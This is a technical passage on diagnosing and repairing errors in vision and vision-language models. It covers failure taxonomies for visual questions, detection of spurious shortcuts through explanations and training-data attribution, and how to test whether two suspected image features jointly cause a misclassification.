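A short answer may contain only one statement but still require several steps. To answer "What area is this insect native to?", a model has to recognise the insect and recall where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, assign each question one of five outcomes by working through a tree of four decisions:

| Decision | Test | Outcome |
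|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | It must answer yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names of the same kind | If not, *unknown entity*, unless the next test applies |
| Did poor image quality prevent recognition? | The researchers damage a recognised picture in steps until the model no longer recognises the subject | If so, *visual-evidence failure* |
| If the model recognises the subject, is its original answer correct? | They compare it with a reference answer, using a language model as judge where necessary | If so, *success* |
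| If the answer is wrong, does naming the subject help? | They ask "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" | *Unrecallable fact* if it helps, *unknown fact* if not |

In one example, a model gave the East Coast of North America as the native area of a pale tussock moth, which comes from Europe and Asia. It recognised the moth when asked by name, so the error must have come after recognition. For a photograph of Mukden Palace, the model gave a wrong location and also failed the recognition test, identifying the building as the Forbidden City.

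Vo and colleagues tested four open models: Gemma 3 (12B), Llama 3.2 Vision (11B), Qwen2.5-VL (7B) and Qwen3-VL (8B). They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from a dataset called PopVQA, and 2,116 about plants and animals from the iNaturalist part of another dataset. They had already removed any question that one of the models could answer with a blank white picture. The ranges below cover all four models:

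| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success | at most 34.9% | at most 20.8% |

Visual-evidence failures are missing from this table because they don't occur naturally in these datasets. Vo and colleagues created them by adding blur, noise and compression to clear pictures.

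They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each decision. A probe receives the model's internal activity before the model starts its answer, and predicts how the test will come out. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models, for the best type of probe:

| Decision | Probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 86.7 | 74.5 |
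| Image quality | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Correct answer | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because all the visual-evidence failures are damaged pictures and the unknown entities are undamaged ones. A probe that only detected damage would do very well. In the last row, the probe is barely better than guessing, and Vo and colleagues call the signal weak.

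They nevertheless used the predictions to choose a repair for each question. Depending on the predicted outcome, GPT-5 restored the picture, identified the subject, rewrote the question to include the subject's name, or supplied relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. On iNaturalist, for example, Qwen3-VL improved from 6.3% to 45.6%.

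The gain in accuracy after help from GPT-5, a stronger model, shows that the help was useful, but it is weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts. Supplying a fact would often help whether the vision model didn't know it or couldn't recall it, which may be why accuracy rose so much even though the probe could hardly distinguish these two cases. A comparison with randomly chosen repairs, or with the same repair for every question, would show how much the choice of repair contributes.

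### When two steps fail at once

Vo and colleagues warn that the five outcomes are not "causal ground truth" and that an error need not have a single identifiable source. The tree nevertheless gives every error exactly one outcome, and the order of the tests can determine which. Suppose a model gives the wrong native area for a moth in a clear photograph:

| Recognises the moth? | Correct when the question names the moth? | Outcome in the tree | Outcome if the named question came first |
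|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Unknown entity | Unknown entity |
| Yes | No | Unknown fact | Unknown fact |
| No | No | Unknown entity | Unknown fact |
| Yes | Yes | Unrecallable fact | Unrecallable fact |

When the model can't recognise the moth and also lacks information about its native area, the tree attributes the error to recognition because that check comes first. But giving the model the moth's name won't correct the answer unless it also gets a reference list of moths and their native areas. The list alone won't help either, because the model can't identify which entry applies.

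If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each repair alone leaves the score at 0 but the two together raise it to 1, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The improvement comes from the combination, like the joint terms in earlier sections. The tree stops at the first failed check, so it classifies the error as a problem with recognition alone.

Failing to recall a fact is a different kind of joint failure. The model can recognise the moth, and it can answer the question when given the moth's name, but it fails when it has to do both. Vo and colleagues cite earlier research which concluded that the model recognises the subject too late in its layers to look up the fact. They also note that a model may pass the yes-or-no recognition test without identifying the subject precisely enough to answer a factual question about it.

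The order of the tests also affects the totals. Suppose a model fails to recognise the subject in 20 of 100 questions, and doesn't know the fact in 40 of the other 80. If it also doesn't know the fact in half of the 20, it lacks the fact in 50 questions, but the tree counts only 40. The overlap could be larger, since a model is likely to know little about a species it can't recognise. Asking the named question for the unrecognised pictures too would reveal the overlap, but would take one more query per picture.

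### Choosing the wrong object or misreading the right one

Another way to avoid stopping at the first failure is to judge each later step by the choice the model actually made. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, do this for scientific figures with several panels, where a model often has to select an object in one panel and find its measurement in another. They check four parts of a written response:

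- *Object*: does it select the right material, species or group?
- *Condition*: does it use the right treatment, time or rule of comparison?
- *Binding*: does it link the selected object to the matching evidence in another panel?
- *Query*: does it read, compare or calculate correctly at that location?

Binding and query are judged for the object that the model selected, even if it selected the wrong one. In a question about the shapes of human and mouse cells, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose the human group instead of the mouse group, but read the human group's plot correctly. In a second question, about a different topic, it chose the right material and series of measurements, but placed the loss of sharp peaks at 150–200°C instead of 200–230°C. Correcting the choice of object would help only with the first question.

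Lu and colleagues applied these checks to 15 models on 251 questions, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge and human-reviewed references. Query errors were the most common type in every model, appearing in 18.73% to 66.53% of responses. Depending on the model, 8.42% to 56.64% of correct answers came with evidence that contained an explicit factual error. These figures describe the models' written explanations, which may not match how the models arrived at their answers.

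An experiment on 57 questions provides more direct evidence about causes, because it changes what the model receives. A hint identified the correct object and condition without giving away the measurement. Separately, extra image tiles showed the figure's four overlapping quarters. The table shows how many times Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the correct reading for the correct target:

| | Full figure only | Full figure and tiles |
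|---|---|---|
| No hint | 29 | 30 |
| Hint | 42 | 39 |

The hint alone adds 13 correct readings and the tiles alone add 1. If their effects were additive, the two together would give 43 correct readings. They give 39, so the interaction is 39 − 42 − 30 + 29 = −4. But the sample is too small to tell whether the repairs interfere with each other. The 95% interval for adding tiles to the hint runs from a loss of 9 correct readings to a gain of 3, which includes the gain of 1 expected if the effects are additive.

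Totals can also hide what happens on individual questions. A question that needs both repairs adds 1 to the interaction, and one that either repair can fix subtracts 1, so the two kinds can cancel out. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B went from 25 correct readings to 32 with the hint and 36 with both repairs. One question that needed both asked for the median of one group in a study after twelve months. With tiles alone, the model chose the wrong group. With the hint alone, it chose the right group but read its median as about 0. With both, it chose the right group and read about 0.5. A test that stopped at the first failure would have revealed only the wrong group, and correcting that would have left the median misread.

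## Finding and repairing errors whose sources do not separate

In every check so far, someone suspected a feature such as the sand, changed it and measured the margin. An engineer with an unfamiliar network often does not know which feature to suspect and hopes to find out from an explanation. Even when the engineer finds the cause, the removal premise may fail, because retraining a network to ignore the sand can change how it responds to everything else.

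### Looking for a cause nobody has named

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a cause that the user doesn't already have in mind. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

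They planted the cause so that they would know the right answer in advance, altering the training pictures of one class with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then applied the same artefact to pictures that the trained network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the altered class, the network counted as spurious. A network counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched, for every class and every artefact. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

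The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Four feature attribution methods produced heat maps. TCAV, a concept activation method, measured how strongly a class depended on a user-defined concept. Influence functions ranked the training images by their estimated effect on a prediction.

For the heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for dog breeds with the tag:

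| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged pictures | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Someone who already suspects the tag will see it highlighted in the maps of tagged pictures. But the maps highlight it almost as clearly when the network doesn't rely on it, and plain gradients highlight it slightly more clearly in that case. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one. Some of these apparent false alarms may reflect a real effect, because a tag that rarely changes the label can still change the margin.

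The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The numbers alone don't quite establish this, because a similarity of 0.4 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps differ a good deal. None of their measures compares two normal networks with each other, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tag and how much from ordinary variation between training runs. Even so, an engineer with only one network has no other maps to compare.

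The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for someone who knew about it. A heat map can highlight the background, but it can't show whether the network responded to the blur or to the background's content. TCAV raised no false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

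In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those not warned about artefacts, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. Among those who were warned, only people using TCAV gave it a median rating below the midpoint of 3 (their median was 2).

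### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) replaces the human user with a second network, a detector that receives one explanation and predicts whether the network being explained is spurious. The explanation method's score is the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. The detector learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then judged explanations of the other 30. The table gives the range of its accuracy over the three artefacts:

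| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, heat maps distinguished the spurious networks almost perfectly, even for pictures without the artefact from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious sign of the problem in those maps.

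This result is compatible with the earlier one. The detector was trained on maps from 70 networks that relied on the artefact it was looking for, so the artefact was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. An engineer with one network and no such collection couldn't train the detector. The detector also outputs only "spurious" or "normal", without the location or nature of the cause. Heat maps therefore contain more information about a network's shortcuts than people can extract from them, but not yet in a form that helps to repair an error.

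### Features common to many errors

An engineer can look for features that many errors share instead of studying one picture at a time. Singla and colleagues, whose analysis of purses and buckles appeared earlier, do this with a system called Barlow. It takes features from a network trained to resist small disturbances, because these features are easier to visualise. For each class, it keeps the 20 features most informative about whether a prediction is wrong. A small decision tree then splits the pictures by these features to find groups that have a high error rate and contain a large share of all the errors.

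A ResNet-50 labelled a set of pictures "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, and 20.93% of these labels were wrong. Among the pictures with a low value for a feature that seemed to track dog collars, 31.84% of the labels were wrong, and these accounted for 45.61% of all errors in the set. These figures imply that the low-value pictures made up about 30% of the set and that the error rate in the rest was about 16%.

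It is tempting to conclude that the network treats a collar as evidence for a ridgeback. But suppose a network ignores collars completely and labels 1,000 pictures "ridgeback", of which 800 are correct. If 75% of the real ridgebacks wear collars but only 50% of the other dogs do, the errors divide like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a collar | 600 | 100 | 14% |
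| Without a collar | 200 | 100 | 33% |

These error rates are close to the real ones, although the imagined network makes no use of collars. A feature common to many failures shows where they are concentrated, which helps in deciding what pictures to collect. Finding out whether the feature causes the failures requires adding and removing collars. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Their features also come from a different network, and the network under examination may not represent collars at all.

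Barlow can also miss errors that come from combinations of features. A tree with two or three levels can describe a group such as "sand and a palm tree". But Barlow chooses its 20 features by how informative each one is alone, so it would discard two features that predict errors only jointly, like the colours of the two lamps.

In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, ten could describe the features behind both of the groupings they examined, and the other four could describe one. One difficulty was that some features responded to several things, such as sky and wires. The practitioners most often proposed collecting more data as a remedy.

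### Tracing an error to the training pictures

The cause of an error may also lie outside the misclassified picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mislabelled sheep as cows when the square was missing. For one such picture, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep and couldn't highlight the square, because the picture didn't contain one.

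Their method looks for the cause in the training pictures. For each training picture, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which gives the direction in which training on that picture would move them. It does the same for the misclassified picture and measures the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{training picture}),\ \nabla_\theta L(\text{test picture})\big)$$

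A small training step on the first picture would lower the loss on the second if the value is positive and raise it if the value is negative. The method then computes how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel of the training picture, which yields a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

In another example, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training pictures showed a dalmatian, which looked like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and its map highlighted the dog.

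Bacha and George tested the maps on small photographs from CIFAR-10, using 50 test pictures and 20 helpful training pictures for each. In every training picture they kept either the highest-scoring pixels or the same number of random pixels, and replaced the rest with the average colour. They then took one training step on the altered picture and measured the change in the test picture's loss, where a negative number is an improvement.

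| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60% of the pixels, so the maps find pixels that matter. But the pixels' contributions don't seem to be additive. If each pixel made a fixed contribution and the map ranked them correctly, each batch would help less than the one before. Instead, going from 10% to 20% of the pixels made the result worse by 0.078, and restoring the lowest-ranked 30% at the end improved it by 0.118. This may partly be because training on a partly erased picture affects the network in odd ways. The test also covered only helpful training pictures, whereas explaining an error usually involves harmful ones,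 and it used a single training step, which is far from retraining the network.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of tracing to vision-language models. Its system, MOSAIC, trains a sparse autoencoder whose features respond to both words and image patches. MOSAIC estimates how an answer would change if a training example had been given more weight, and divides this influence among the sparse features and then among phrases and image regions.

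The features the method identifies affect the model's answers. When Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential features from a small Gemma model, 38.3% of its answers to questions about photographs changed, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active features. They also contrast one correct answer with one incorrect answer, for which the influential training examples contained the object that had misled the model. This comparison illustrates how the method applies to errors but does not test it, and they acknowledge that they still need stronger checks against actual retraining.

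They also recomputed the influences after removing the picture from the input. The ranking of sparse features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 over six combinations of model and dataset, but the ranking of training examples largely reversed, with correlations of −0.80 to −0.56. A training example's influence on an answer therefore depends on what else the model receives, so there is no fixed influence to subtract.

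### Changing one property at a time

Counterfactual methods look for a change that would correct the error. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* does this without generating new images, by comparing regions of the misclassified image with regions of correctly classified ones, both for whole objects and for their parts. This comparison can reveal a change sufficient to correct the error, but such a change may not fully explain it. If the error requires both the sand and the palm tree, a method that returns only the sand doesn't show the engineer that the palm tree also contributed.

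Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a named property in small steps. For example, they use an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur and record the network's output as it changes. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step. To rule out noise, they compare it with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the steps.

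The intermediate steps matter because a model's response can reverse direction as a feature changes. In Penzel and Denzler's hypothetical example, an age-estimation model rates a young person as older when their brown hair turns grey, but as young again when it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown hair with white hair would show no effect.

Three networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When the fur of a light dog was darkened, both biased networks changed their answers and the ordinary one didn't. Yet their scores for the response to fur colour were almost the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. A large response to fur colour on a single picture is therefore not enough to identify a biased network.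 Averaging over all the dark cats in the test set separated the networks better, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME, at predicting whether an edit to the fur would change the network's answer. For the attribution methods, they measured how much the heat map changed between the original and the edited picture.

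| Network | Gradual interventions | Six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1% | 84.7–84.8% |
| Biased, dark cats | 84.3% | 58.6–67.7% |
| Biased, dark dogs | 82.2% | 56.5–67.1% |

The advantage for the biased networks is large but unsurprising, because the score is calculated from the outputs during the same edit whose result it is meant to predict. The comparison is better evidence against inferring an edit's effect from changes in heat maps than it is for the score. That inference is also unnecessary when an engineer can edit the fur and look at the new answer.

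As Penzel and Denzler point out, this method also requires someone to name the suspected property. The editing model can fail, though a person can check the edited pictures. Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur and the background separately but never together, so their results don't show whether the effect of darkening one depends on the other.

### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Suppose the search succeeds and the engineer retrains the network to ignore the background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a network to exploit others that nobody has identified. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues found that mitigating one known shortcut increased the network's reliance on another known shortcut. Their benchmark, UrbanCars, contains two shortcuts, the background and an object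 that tends to appear with the car.

The loss of helpful evidence described earlier can look like the same effect even if no shortcut gets stronger, and Alavi derives a condition for it. Suppose a bird contributes 1.5 to the margin, and the background and a watermark contribute 2 each, positively if they agree with the label and negatively if they don't. Retraining removes the background's term and leaves the others alone:

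| Pictures | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark both agree | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| Only the background disagrees | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both disagree | −2.5 | −0.5 |

After the repair, the classifier gets pictures with a misleading watermark wrong, though it got them right before. In general, this happens to a group when its margin before the repair is positive but no larger than the supporting term that the repair removes. The lowest margin still rises, here from −2.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as retraining covers more shortcuts. Retraining doesn't have to cover them all, because the classifier gets every group right once the bird's contribution exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts' contributions.

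Alavi checked the rule on simulated data with three or five shortcuts. Accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When only half of the training examples had edited shortcuts, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the network still relied partly on the shortcuts that the repair was meant to remove.

The same drop in accuracy can thus occur because the network has only lost helpful evidence, as in the table, or because retraining has made it rely more on the watermark. Only the second is literally amplification, and only it violates the removal premise. An engineer can tell which happened by measuring the effect of adding and removing the watermark, both before and after retraining. Retraining can also rescale all the margins, so the useful number is the watermark's effect divided by the bird's.

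Researchers still understand little about how several shortcuts interact in real networks. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing a transformer's reliance on several shortcuts at once and reports good results overall, but leaves this question open. It suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one may make a model rely less on the strong one. It also suggests that a single patch may contain information about several shortcuts, in which case a method that works patch by patch can't suppress one without affecting the others.

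The edits can introduce errors of their own. Systems that retrain on edited pictures often use one program to change the background and another to check that the object has survived. If the checker accepts a picture in which the cow has become something else, the network learns to call that "cow". Alavi calculates how large the share of such pictures can be before some group goes wrong:

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

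Here $p$ is the share of training pictures in which the object itself agrees with the label, $R$ is the sum of the log-odds that each remaining shortcut agrees with the label, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. If $p$ is 98% and the one remaining shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, the limit is about 8%. With no remaining shortcuts, it is 50%. With two such shortcuts, the formula gives a negative number, so even perfect edits to the other shortcuts wouldn't be enough.

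The formula assumes some noise in the data. In a noiseless simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, restored some tolerance of bad edits.

Alavi's full procedure uses a network's own mistakes to propose edits, tests them against the margin and retrains the network. With automatically generated edits, it outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but performed worse than with exact edits.

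### Testing two suspects together

An engineer who suspects two features of causing an error can test them directly, however they were identified. Suppose a network labels a cow "camel" in a picture that contains both sand and a palm tree.

1. Fix the score as the "cow" logit minus the "camel" logit, and record the label as well in case a third class wins.
2. Make three edited copies: one with the sand replaced, one with the palm tree replaced and one with both replaced.
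3. Make control edits that use the same tool but leave the suspected property in place, such as replacing the sand with other sand.
4. Compute the interaction from the four margins, as in the four-picture check.
5. Repeat with different replacements and on other pictures.
6. Apply the repair and measure every combination of animal, ground and tree on pictures that played no part in choosing it.

The controls matter because the engineer chose this picture for its low margin. Alavi points out that almost any large edit shifts an extreme margin, so a rise after removing the sand may have little to do with sand. The controls also show how much noise to expect. If they typically shift the margin by 0.3 in either direction, the three edited pictures together can produce an interaction of about 0.5 by chance.

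Leaving noise aside, four simple results are possible:

| Original | Sand replaced | Palm tree replaced | Both replaced | Interaction | Conclusion for this picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | The sand lowered the margin by 2 and the palm tree by 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | Either one is enough to cause the error, so a repair must deal with both |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | The error requires both, so removing either corrects it |
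| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Neither suspect caused the error |

Only the first result justifies giving the sand and the palm tree separate shares of the error. The second and third still show which repair works, but not how to divide the error between them. The last result also has an interaction of zero, so the interaction should never be reported without the four margins. This last result may mean that the picture has too little evidence for "cow", or that it lacks a cue the network learned to rely on, like the red square.

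If the engineer first replaced the sand with a meadow, the label may have changed because grass is itself a shortcut for "cow". A second replacement, such as gravel or snow, would show whether removing the sand is enough without adding grass. If the margin rises with every replacement, the sand is the likelier cause. If it rises only with the meadow, the engineer has found a second shortcut instead of a repair. If the interaction is zero with one replacement and large with another, any statement about separate contributions has to name the replacement.

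A repair to the network needs a broader test than a repair to one picture. Accuracy on cows on sand should improve, but the engineer also has to check camels on sand, which the network may have recognised partly by the sand. If accuracy on camels falls while the palm tree's relative effect stays the same, the network has lost a useful cue, and the engineer must either accept the loss or provide more evidence for the animal itself. If the palm tree's relative effect has grown, the four margins from the old network no longer describe the new one, and the engineer has to start the test again.

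If every group improves or stays the same, the repair works for the properties that the engineer varied, but it may still fail for others. As Alavi notes, two causal accounts of the same training data can agree on every picture and differ on which cues will hold elsewhere, so no analysis of those pictures alone can rule out a shortcut based on a property that nobody varied.
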